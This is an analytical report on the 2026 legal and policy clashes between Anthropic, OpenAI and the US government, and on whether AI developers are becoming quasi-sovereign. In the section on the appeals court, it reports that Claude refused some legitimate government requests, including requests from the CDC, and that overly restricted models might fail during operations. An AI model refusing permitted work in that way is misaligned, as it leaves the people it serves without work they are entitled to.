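Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, cites two people familiar with the matter who put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places both below it. The difference matters little here, because even a company that fully met level 3 could not reliably keep out a skilled intelligence service.

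The reviews are not public, and a low rating doesn't mean that anyone has stolen a model. But if the rating is accurate, it weakens the case for relying on restricted access. Unless the two developers' networks are secure, Anthropic can't control which companies use Mythos, and neither developer can keep its cryptographic methods secret. The developers said in their joint statement that they had tightened security around their most capable models, but gave no details.

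Mehta reports that experts want stronger safeguards, more investment and more government oversight. RAND expected that a company would need help from national security agencies to reach level 5. A company that got this help would depend on the US government for protection from foreign spies, and the agencies would probably learn much more about how the company works.

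## Who controls the strongest AI models, their developer or its government?

Anthropic and OpenAI may need the US government's help to keep foreign spies out of their networks, but Anthropic spent much of 2026 fighting it in court. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, and the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to national security. In June the government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and during the year it also sought access to new models before their release. The government showed that it can shut a developer out of military work and interrupt the supply of a commercial model, but it did not get Claude on the terms it had demanded.

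### Two limits on military use

The most detailed public account of the dispute is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used special versions called Claude Gov. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It also gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

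Anthropic's rules for the military were looser than its rules for ordinary customers. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. An American military hacker could therefore use Claude for work that would get a Russian or Chinese hacker banned.

Two prohibitions remained, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the opinion in the second lawsuit, gives an example of autonomous warfare in which Claude would identify a military target by itself, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the weapon.

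Anthropic had different reasons for each limit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons without a person, given how grave a mistake could be. This objection could disappear as models improve. His objection to mass surveillance was mainly about the law. He argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be legal and still dangerous. He also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

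Both limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see the military's requests on Pentagon systems and had no technical way to enforce its policy there. SpaceX, by contrast, can disconnect a Starlink terminal during a battle.

### From "all lawful uses" to a ban

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

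The Pentagon became more suspicious during the talks, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion, mentions media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about its technology's role in the operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it took any action against Anthropic, that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

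Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies prioritise orders for national defence. Lin later pointed out that the two threats were contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

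On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" do so. He did accept that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this applied to Amazon and Google, which have military contracts and also supply Anthropic with computing power.

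Afterwards, on 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum to justify the designation, and the next day Hegseth signed determinations under two different laws. In the memorandum, Michael complained that Anthropic wanted to restrict the military beyond what the law required, had become hostile in the press and had questioned a military operation. He also accused the company of demanding an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits.

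This is the best evidence for Hegseth's complaint that Anthropic wanted a veto, since an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company to answer the phone. But it concerned only the two prohibited uses, and Anthropic could not stop the military from going ahead without permission. Michael himself did not act as if the company were dangerous. On 4 March, two days after writing his memorandum, he emailed Amodei a new draft contract and told him "we are very close here".

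OpenAI had announced its own deal to supply AI to the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. In an internal memo published in early March, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was taking over his customer. The deal supported Hegseth's statement to him on 24 February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. Some employees of OpenAI and Google nevertheless filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in their personal capacities.

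### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court. The older law, Section 3252, dates from 2010 and covers the Pentagon's most sensitive systems. The newer one is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Their definitions of a supply chain risk look similar, but the differences mattered a great deal.

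| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What the government may do | Exclude the supplier from work on sensitive national security systems | Bar an agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
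| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

### The California ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She held that Section 3252 targets covert acts such as hacking or planting malicious code. Under her reading, a supplier that openly insists on a contract term, and offers to help the customer move to a competitor if they can't agree, is not an adversary trying to subvert a system.

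The government's account of the danger had also changed during the case. In mid-March Michael declared that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. By 24 March Michael wrote only about the risk from future updates. But each update is a new model, which the Pentagon and its contractors test before deciding whether to install it. Lin noted that many suppliers could hide something in an update, so the risk did not distinguish Anthropic.

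Hegseth had also skipped steps that Congress required. He stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The Pentagon's own rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael did the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

Lin then found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael's memorandum cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason to consider it a greater risk, and Hegseth attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin was not persuaded, because the two limits had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. She also found that the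 government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by penalising it without first giving it notice and a chance to respond.

The government did not defend Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorised it. Lin also ruled against the agencies that had issued final orders to carry out Trump's ban. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

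### The D.C. Circuit's majority

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The United States was then at war with Iran, and the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained" financial risk. Anthropic had told Lin that the full set of penalties could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone.

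In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* notes that Trump appointed both. The judges relied on the broader wording of the 2018 act. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), Katsas read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. Neither word requires a bad motive. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude's operation to deny some of its functions when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Katsas assumed that the company had "noble intentions" but held that they made no difference.

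He also found evidence of a practical risk. Claude's restrictions had stopped it from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion", and the dispute over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Anthropic can't reach an installed model, but he did not find this decisive, because the company shapes how each new version behaves and the Pentagon can't keep using old ones forever. As for less intrusive measures, in his view Hegseth could make "a clean break" without first examining every contractor's use of Claude.

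The evidence of refusals is weaker than it seems. Lin examined one case, from 2025, in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Katsas's point about future versions is stronger, because tests before installation can miss refusals that occur only in unusual circumstances, which are common in war.

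Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. He accepted that Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but saw no causal link between the speech and the exclusion. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a large contract in 2025 despite years of this campaigning, and it kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026. It acted only when the company refused the contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. On due process, the majority held that urgency justified acting first and hearing Anthropic afterwards. The Pentagon sent its reasons on 19 March, received a reply and declined on 3 June to reverse its decision.

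The two courts drew opposite conclusions about motive from much of the same chronology. The order of events can't settle the question, because Anthropic made its final refusal and its public criticism in the same statement on 26 February. Michael's memorandum is better evidence, because it lists both the contract terms and the company's behaviour in the press as reasons. This suggests that the publicity mattered, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon would have tolerated a quiet refusal. The case for urgency is weak, since Hegseth gave the military up to six months to stop using the allegedly dangerous product.

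### The dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have struck the designation down because the 2018 act did not authorise it, so she did not reach the free speech question. The act lists sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, then adds "or otherwise manipulate". In her view, that wording is about subversive acts carried out by deception. She concluded that the act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

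Henderson also said that, under the ruling, whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Kevin Frazier takes a similar view of the statute in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), criticising the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe the threats it had in mind.

The majority has a reasonable textual argument. Congress had the older law as a model in 2018 and replaced "an adversary" with "any person", so it apparently wanted to cover more people. But the majority defines manipulation so broadly that almost every AI developer fits the definition. OpenAI and Google also train their models to refuse some requests. If training a model to refuse is enough, the main limit on a designation is the secretary's judgement that the designation is necessary, which the court was very reluctant to question.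 CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic, warns that the ruling lets officials use the law to pressure suppliers.

### Who won?

The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower Section 3252, so both rulings stand. After Lin's injunction in March, the administration removed the labels covered by her case and let government employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But the designation under the 2018 act still bars contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, as MeriTalk explained after the April decision. Anthropic lost its military business but kept its right to sell to the rest of the government, and to military contractors for non-military work.

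The Pentagon won the part of the dispute over its own systems, where it no longer has to accept Anthropic's limits because it can use other companies' models. It failed to make Anthropic supply Claude without those limits, and the attempt to cut the company off from every military contractor failed in court.

These results may change. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, and a rehearing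 might not change the result. The government has also appealed against Lin's injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June the government imposed export controls on the generally available Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

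The control applied to foreigners, but Americans lost access too, most likely because the developer couldn't tell which users were foreign. Under American rules, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology can count as an export. A developer can block connections from a particular country, but it usually doesn't know the nationality of everyone who uses a business customer's account. Until it can check, the safest way to comply is to switch the model off completely.

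Anthropic complied, and the government prevailed much more quickly here than in the Pentagon dispute. In April Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview, but by the summer officials had a say in who could use its successor.

An export control is also harder to challenge in court than a supply chain designation. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American export control law, exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules on judicial review of government agencies. Lin relied partly on those rules when she set aside the Pentagon's designation. A company facing an export control order could still argue that the government had violated its constitutional rights, but a court would probably hesitate to overrule officials on foreign policy.

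The Pentagon's designation mainly affected Anthropic and its American customers. The June order also took the models away from customers in Europe and elsewhere who had broken no rules and were not in any dispute with Washington. A European ministry that builds a service on an American model runs the same risk of losing access that the International Criminal Court ran with Microsoft. Keeping an open model in reserve would reduce the risk, though that model might be weaker.

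### Access before release

A government that sees a model before the public does can look for dangers and prepare its own defences. It also gets a head start in using the model. Anthropic gave officials this kind of access in April, while it was suing the government. It briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos Preview, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei discussed further cooperation with White House officials. Lin cites news reports from the time indicating that the NSA and NASA had begun to use the model.

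The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so if the reports were right, one part of the department was using Anthropic's most sensitive model while the department's lawyers defended the decision to call the company a security risk. Lin treated this cooperation as evidence that the government did not believe Anthropic was a saboteur. A defender of the Pentagon could answer that testing software for weaknesses is less risky than relying on a model in battle.

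On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on earlier government access to new models, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages. An executive order instructs federal agencies. It can bind a private company only if the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power, so an order on early access does not by itself require a developer to hand over a model.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. Trump signed it with AI companies on 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit's decision. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that a separate executive order tells federal agencies to use the term but leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged.

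Reuters reported that on 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor that a company selects and pays is less independent than a government inspector and has no power to stop a release.

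A court would not normally enforce the accord against a company that misses one of these dates. But the company would disappoint a government that can exclude it from military contracts and restrict its exports. In 2026 Washington did both to one of the six companies. The others almost certainly noticed, so they have a commercial reason to meet the dates even though the accord is legally voluntary.

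### Should an elected government have the last word?

Trump and Hegseth argued that decisions about war belong to the elected president, not to "unelected tech executives". This is a serious argument, because nobody elected Amodei and soldiers should not have to consult a supplier's terms of service during an operation. The law already forbids some uses of weapons and surveillance, and Congress can forbid more. If each supplier could add its own prohibitions, the armed forces would have to follow several sets of private rules that voters could not change.

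The second part of the government's case concerns the continuity of military operations in war. The D.C. Circuit's majority took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly restricted models shutting down and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed a brief for the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its product.

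Anthropic replied that a developer knows best where its own model fails, and Amodei presented the two limits as conclusions from how Claude behaves. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer can say a plane is unsafe above a certain speed without claiming to command the air force. This defence works for the limit on autonomous weapons but less well for the limit on surveillance, which also rested on a political judgement that American law is out of date. Companies are free to make such judgements about what they sell, but knowing where a model fails does not support this one.

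The other part of Anthropic's case is due process. Even if a government may choose its suppliers freely, it should give notice, state its reasons and consider milder measures before it labels a company a threat. The government's penalties also affect people outside the dispute. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency that regulates medicines.

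The two cases conflict less than the rhetoric suggests. The argument from elected authority is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could do this, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the change. The argument does not justify penalizing Anthropic's dealings with other customers, and the government did not try to defend the broadest of those penalties in court. The main remaining dispute is whether the Pentagon may also keep Claude out of the systems its contractors use for military work, and what it must prove before doing so.

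### What leverage each side kept

The government's strongest power over a developer is export control, because it affects the developer's whole business and takes effect at once. The supply chain label is narrower but will last until a court or the Pentagon removes it. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic but did not, so the courts in these two cases did not have to decide whether the Act could force a developer to supply a model without its usual restrictions. Forcing a developer to train a model differently would be hard, because the Pentagon would need the cooperation of the researchers who train it.

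Anthropic kept the right to refuse, but it lost a lot by doing so. It still has some power because officials want the next model, which only the developer can train. The Pentagon can keep running a model it has already installed, so the developer has little power during a battle but a good deal over several years.

That power depends on being better than the competition. Hegseth could do without Claude because OpenAI was ready to supply the Pentagon within hours. If the leading developers had all insisted on the same two limits, he would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or try to force one of the companies to drop the limits. But competitors may break antitrust law if they agree on what to refuse a customer, and each has a reason to take a contract that another turns down.

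## Are AI developers becoming quasi-sovereign?

In 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and stayed in business, but it switched off two models overnight when it received an export control order. Few suppliers could refuse the Pentagon and stay in business, but any company might have obeyed the order. Whether an AI developer is quasi-sovereign therefore depends on which state powers the term refers to.

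### Four kinds of sovereignty, turned into tests

The political scientist Stephen Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, separates four things that people mean by sovereignty:

1. Legal recognition: other states accept a state as an equal that can make treaties.
2. Exclusion of outside authority: nobody outside the state has authority over what happens inside it.
3. Effective control at home: the state has a working system of authority and can regulate what people there do.
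4. Control of flows across borders: the state can regulate the movement of goods, money, people and ideas.

Krasner stresses that a state can have some of these without the others. Zaire's government in the 1990s had legal recognition but little control of the country. Eastern European states during the Cold War had recognition too, but the Soviet Union shaped their institutions and chose their leaders. Krasner's *Recognition: Organized Hypocrisy Once Again* (2013) gives the reverse example of Somaliland, which governed itself effectively although no state recognised it at the time. The United States deals with Taiwan through an institute that is an embassy in all but name.

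A company without legal recognition might therefore still be quasi-sovereign. The table gives a test for whether a company has each kind of sovereignty.

| Kind of sovereignty | Test for a company | Result for a frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal recognition | Do states make treaties with it? | Fails: it signs contracts and non-binding declarations |
| Exclusion of outside authority | Can it disregard a government's valid order and carry on? | Fails at home; abroad, it may have to leave the market |
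| Effective control at home | Can it make rules for its own service and enforce them? | Mostly passes |
| Control of flows across borders | Can it decide who uses its models and prevent others from copying them? | Passes only in part |

A developer's nearest equivalent to a territory is its service, where it writes the rules, looks for violations and closes accounts without asking a court. It has less control over who uses the service and what happens to its outputs, because resellers let banned users back in and rivals train their models on those outputs. States also struggle to stop smuggling, so this weakness alone would not disqualify a company from being quasi-sovereign.

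The test of outside authority most weakens the case that AI developers are becoming quasi-sovereign. Krasner describes several ways in which outsiders override a state's autonomy, and they fit the events of 2026 well. In coercion, a stronger party makes credible threats but the target can still refuse, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. In imposition, the target is too weak to refuse, as Anthropic was when the government introduced export controls in June. In contracting, both sides expect to gain. Fried writes that the government reportedly lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and let officials see future models before release. This was a bargain, but Anthropic agreed to it while its two newest models were switched off.

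A frontier developer therefore has a good deal of control over its own service, but no legal recognition and little protection against its home government. By these tests, it is more like a self-governing province than a small country.

### Microsoft's "Digital Switzerland"

Technology companies claimed a higher status for themselves before today's AI developers became important. In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a security conference that the industry should become a "trusted and neutral Digital Switzerland" that would protect customers everywhere and refuse to help any government attack them. Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017) called on governments to sign a treaty committing them to protect civilians from state cyberattacks in peacetime.

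States have not adopted such a treaty. In April 2018, 34 companies, including Microsoft and Facebook, signed their own agreement, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. They pledged not to help governments attack innocent civilians and businesses. None of the original signatories came from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

In *Digital Switzerlands* (2019), the law professor Kristen Eichensehr found two claims in Smith's phrase. One is parity, meaning that companies stand beside governments rather than beneath them, and the other is neutrality between governments. Eichensehr took both seriously but thought each had limits.

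Her evidence for parity includes several lawsuits against the American government. In 2016 Apple refused to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Microsoft challenged orders that prevented it from telling customers when investigators had asked for their data, and the Justice Department agreed to issue fewer of them. Microsoft also refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed with it.

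These cases show that a company can make a government change course, but also that the government has other ways to get what it wants. The FBI paid someone else to break into the iPhone. Microsoft had won the Irish case under the old law, but before the Supreme Court could decide it, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which covers data stored abroad. A company that proposes a Digital Geneva Convention also accepts that it isn't a state's equal, because it is asking states to make a treaty that it can't make itself.

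The claim to neutrality has held up less well. In 2018 officials at the security company FireEye acknowledged that they removed American and allied intruders from customers' networks but did not publicise the intrusions. In 2022 Microsoft openly helped Ukraine in its war with Russia. Smith might reply that he had promised "100 percent defense and zero percent offense", and that protecting Ukrainian ministries was defence. That rule is coherent, but it is not what Swiss neutrality traditionally meant.

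Frontier AI developers make even less effort to be neutral. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies should keep an advantage over authoritarian rivals in AI. His company doesn't offer Claude in China, while its rules for the American military allow offensive cyber operations, which Smith's formula would exclude.

### Bremmer's technopolar world

Some writers think companies have gained sovereignty without needing to be neutral. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, summarised his 2021 Foreign Affairs article in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* He described a "technopolar" order in which the largest technology companies compete with states for influence. He argued that they can do so because they built the digital world, write its rules and own more and more of the infrastructure that governments need.

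Bremmer's main example is from January 2021. After a crowd attacked the US Capitol, Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump from their platforms, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that the rioters had used. The companies acted on their own initiative and faster than Congress or the courts. In Krasner's terms, this was effective control at home, because each company enforced rules on its own service. In another example, Bremmer wrongly credited Microsoft with discovering the SolarWinds intrusion, which FireEye found.

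Bremmer pointed out that states still have ways to restrain technology companies, because the companies' servers, staff and money are in territories that states govern. He also expected companies to behave differently from one another. "Globalists" want governments to leave them alone, "nationalists" serve their home state, and "techno-utopians" follow founders who hope to take over the state's responsibilities.

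By 2025 Bremmer had changed his emphasis. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he argued that companies had become still more powerful but that geopolitics had regained importance too. Export bans and trade barriers had hurt globalists such as Apple, while "national champions" such as Microsoft and Palantir profited from their ties to Washington. Some techno-utopians were now trying to capture the state rather than escape it. Elon Musk spent nearly $300 million to help Trump return to office and then received wide authority over the federal government. Bremmer now mainly feared that corporate and state power would fuse, with few checks on either.

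The revised argument fits the evidence better, though Musk is weak evidence for it. He left his government role within weeks of Bremmer's article, and his alliance with Trump depended on the two men getting along, but they quarrelled publicly in June 2025. Fusion also differs from sovereignty, because a company that gains power by working through its government becomes more influential but less able to act against that government's wishes.

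### Are states taking control back?

Stephen Weymouth (2025), in *Digital Disintegration*, explains the revival of state power as a reaction to the companies. He calls the firms that dominate advanced AI "digital warlords" because they flourish, as warlords do, where institutions are weak. Their power comes from owning things that everyone else needs to build or use AI, rather than from governing people by force. Nvidia, for example, supplies 92 per cent of the graphics processors in data centres, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 65 per cent of the world's contract-manufactured chips. Nvidia's programming interface, CUDA, has become the usual standard for AI development, so a decision by Nvidia can affect programmers everywhere.

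Weymouth thinks existing international institutions can do little about this because trade agreements were meant to constrain states, not firms. Governments have therefore turned to export controls, bans on foreign platforms and what he calls techno-blocs, in which a few governments and companies agree to share chips, energy, money or market access and keep others out. The governments gain some authority over the technology, and the companies gain customers and resources.

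Weymouth exaggerates when he places the warlords outside domestic regulation. Nvidia has an overwhelming share of its market, which gives it power over its customers, but American export controls still determine which chips it may sell to China. His account of how states respond has proved more accurate. The June 2026 order, imposed less than a year after his article, was an export control on AI models themselves.

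Anu Bradford (2026), a legal scholar who studies technology regulation, points out, however, that governments hesitate to restrain technology companies because they need the companies for economic growth and national security. Her point is compatible with Weymouth's, since Washington can tightly restrict who receives an American model abroad while doing very little to limit the developer's size or profits at home.

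### The case for AI developers as powers in their own right

Segal describes the leading AI developers as indispensable partners for states and as geopolitical actors themselves. Fried calls them "strategic institutions" whose decisions affect military planning and the resilience of democracies. Both writers doubt that the balance between companies and governments is settled. Segal warns that companies could set technical standards before governments make rules, or cut weaker states off from their models in a tax dispute.

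The claim that AI developers are becoming quasi-sovereign is more convincing for smaller states. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* (2026), an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, observes that small and middle-sized countries are struggling to get commercial AI products from American and Chinese firms. Such a country can't order Anthropic to reopen an account the way Washington ordered it to close many. For that country, a developer's terms of service may be as hard to change as another state's law.

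#### What the companies lack

The obvious objection to calling AI developers quasi-sovereign is that they have no territory, army or citizens, and can't tax or imprison anyone. Their data centres stand on land that a state governs and depend on that state's police and soldiers for protection. The American government needed no force when it sent Anthropic its directive in June, because the company's executives live under American law and had no intention of breaking it.

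Users are a poor substitute for citizens. Eichensehr notes that users choose a company, whereas most people acquire citizenship at birth, and that users can leave, though often with some trouble. But they have no vote on how the company treats them. She asks whether companies that claim a state's status should also accept a state's duties, such as transparency and due process. Anthropic accused the Pentagon of denying it due process, and the two courts that heard its lawsuits disagreed on that claim. The Constitution doesn't require Anthropic itself to give due process to a customer it bans.

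Pope Leo XIV made a related objection in his encyclical of May 2026, which Fried quotes. He rejected the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern". This objection concerns legitimacy, so it would still apply if a company became strong enough to pass all four tests.

#### Expertise and money

Defenders of the quasi-sovereign view reply that a government can't easily replace what the developers know. According to Segal, the ability to build new models and the best understanding of their weaknesses are mostly inside the companies. Officials can stop a release without understanding the model, but they can't build the next one. This knowledge gives a developer real bargaining power, but that power belongs as much to a few hundred researchers, who can leave for a competitor, as to the company.

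The other reply is about money. The US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times as much. In February 2026 OpenAI researchers, whom Segal quotes, called it "plausible" that private spending on advanced AI exceeded the military research budgets of nearly every country.

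These comparisons suggest why governments depend on companies for new models, but they overstate any one company's power. The $109 billion covers the whole American AI industry, and the government figure leaves out defence. A state can also collect taxes every year, whereas a developer has to keep attracting investors and customers. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that this may become difficult because a frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, while open and Chinese competitors give away models that are only slightly weaker.

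#### Agreements with foreign governments

AI developers also deal directly with foreign governments. Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government in February 2025 on using AI in public services, and OpenAI signed one that July. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a data centre project in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, as the first partnership under its OpenAI for Countries programme.

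These documents are weak evidence of sovereignty, since an arms manufacturer or an oil company might sign similar ones. The British memoranda are not binding. The Abu Dhabi project needs advanced American chips, which require export licences from Washington, and OpenAI developed it in coordination with the American government. A foreign state that wanted such a data centre would have to satisfy both the company and the company's home state.

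The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is better evidence. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web. The United States did not sign, so American companies made a joint commitment with foreign governments that their own government had not made. Google and Meta did not sign either. The signatories promised to allow outside testing of models "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

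Keeping such a promise against the US government's wishes would be a sign of independence, but no company has done so. Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic weaknesses less than a month after the signing. These may not count as incidents, but the companies told the US government about them first.

OpenAI has also proposed a larger role for governments. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, suggested the United States use its lead to build an international body for AI safety, possibly with China as a member. His model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Like Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention, the suggestion came from a company but left states to make the rules.

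### The East India Company

The East India Company began as a trading business and became a sovereign power. *The Invisible Charter* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that frontier AI developers are following the same path. In its account, countries come to rely on AI systems that they can't inspect, copy or refuse, and the developers' norms gradually replace the countries' own.

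#### What the charters granted

Queen Elizabeth I gave the East India Company its first charter on 31 December 1600. The charter gave the company's members a 15-year monopoly on English trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan. The company could make rules for its own employees and punish them with fines or prison, as long as the rules did not conflict with English law. The Crown could end the arrangement with two years' notice if the trade proved unprofitable to the kingdom. *Charter of the East India Company*, an annotated extract, points out that the company's Dutch rival had explicit powers to wage war and conduct diplomacy, which the English charter did not include.

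Later kings added these powers. In 1661 Charles II let the company build forts, try civil and criminal cases, and make war or peace with non-Christian peoples. It could mint coins at Bombay from 1677, and a charter of 1683 let it raise troops and impose martial law. But the same charter reserved to the Crown ultimate sovereignty over the company's forts and the right to intervene in questions of war and peace. In 1689 the directors resolved that revenue from territory must "make us a nation in India". Victories at Plassey in 1757 and Buxar in 1764 gave the company the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa.

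The East India Company met Krasner's tests of sovereignty far better than any AI developer does. It governed territory, taxed the inhabitants, commanded an army and made treaties with Indian rulers. But it never fully escaped the authority of the British state, which had created it and could change its charter.

#### How the state took control

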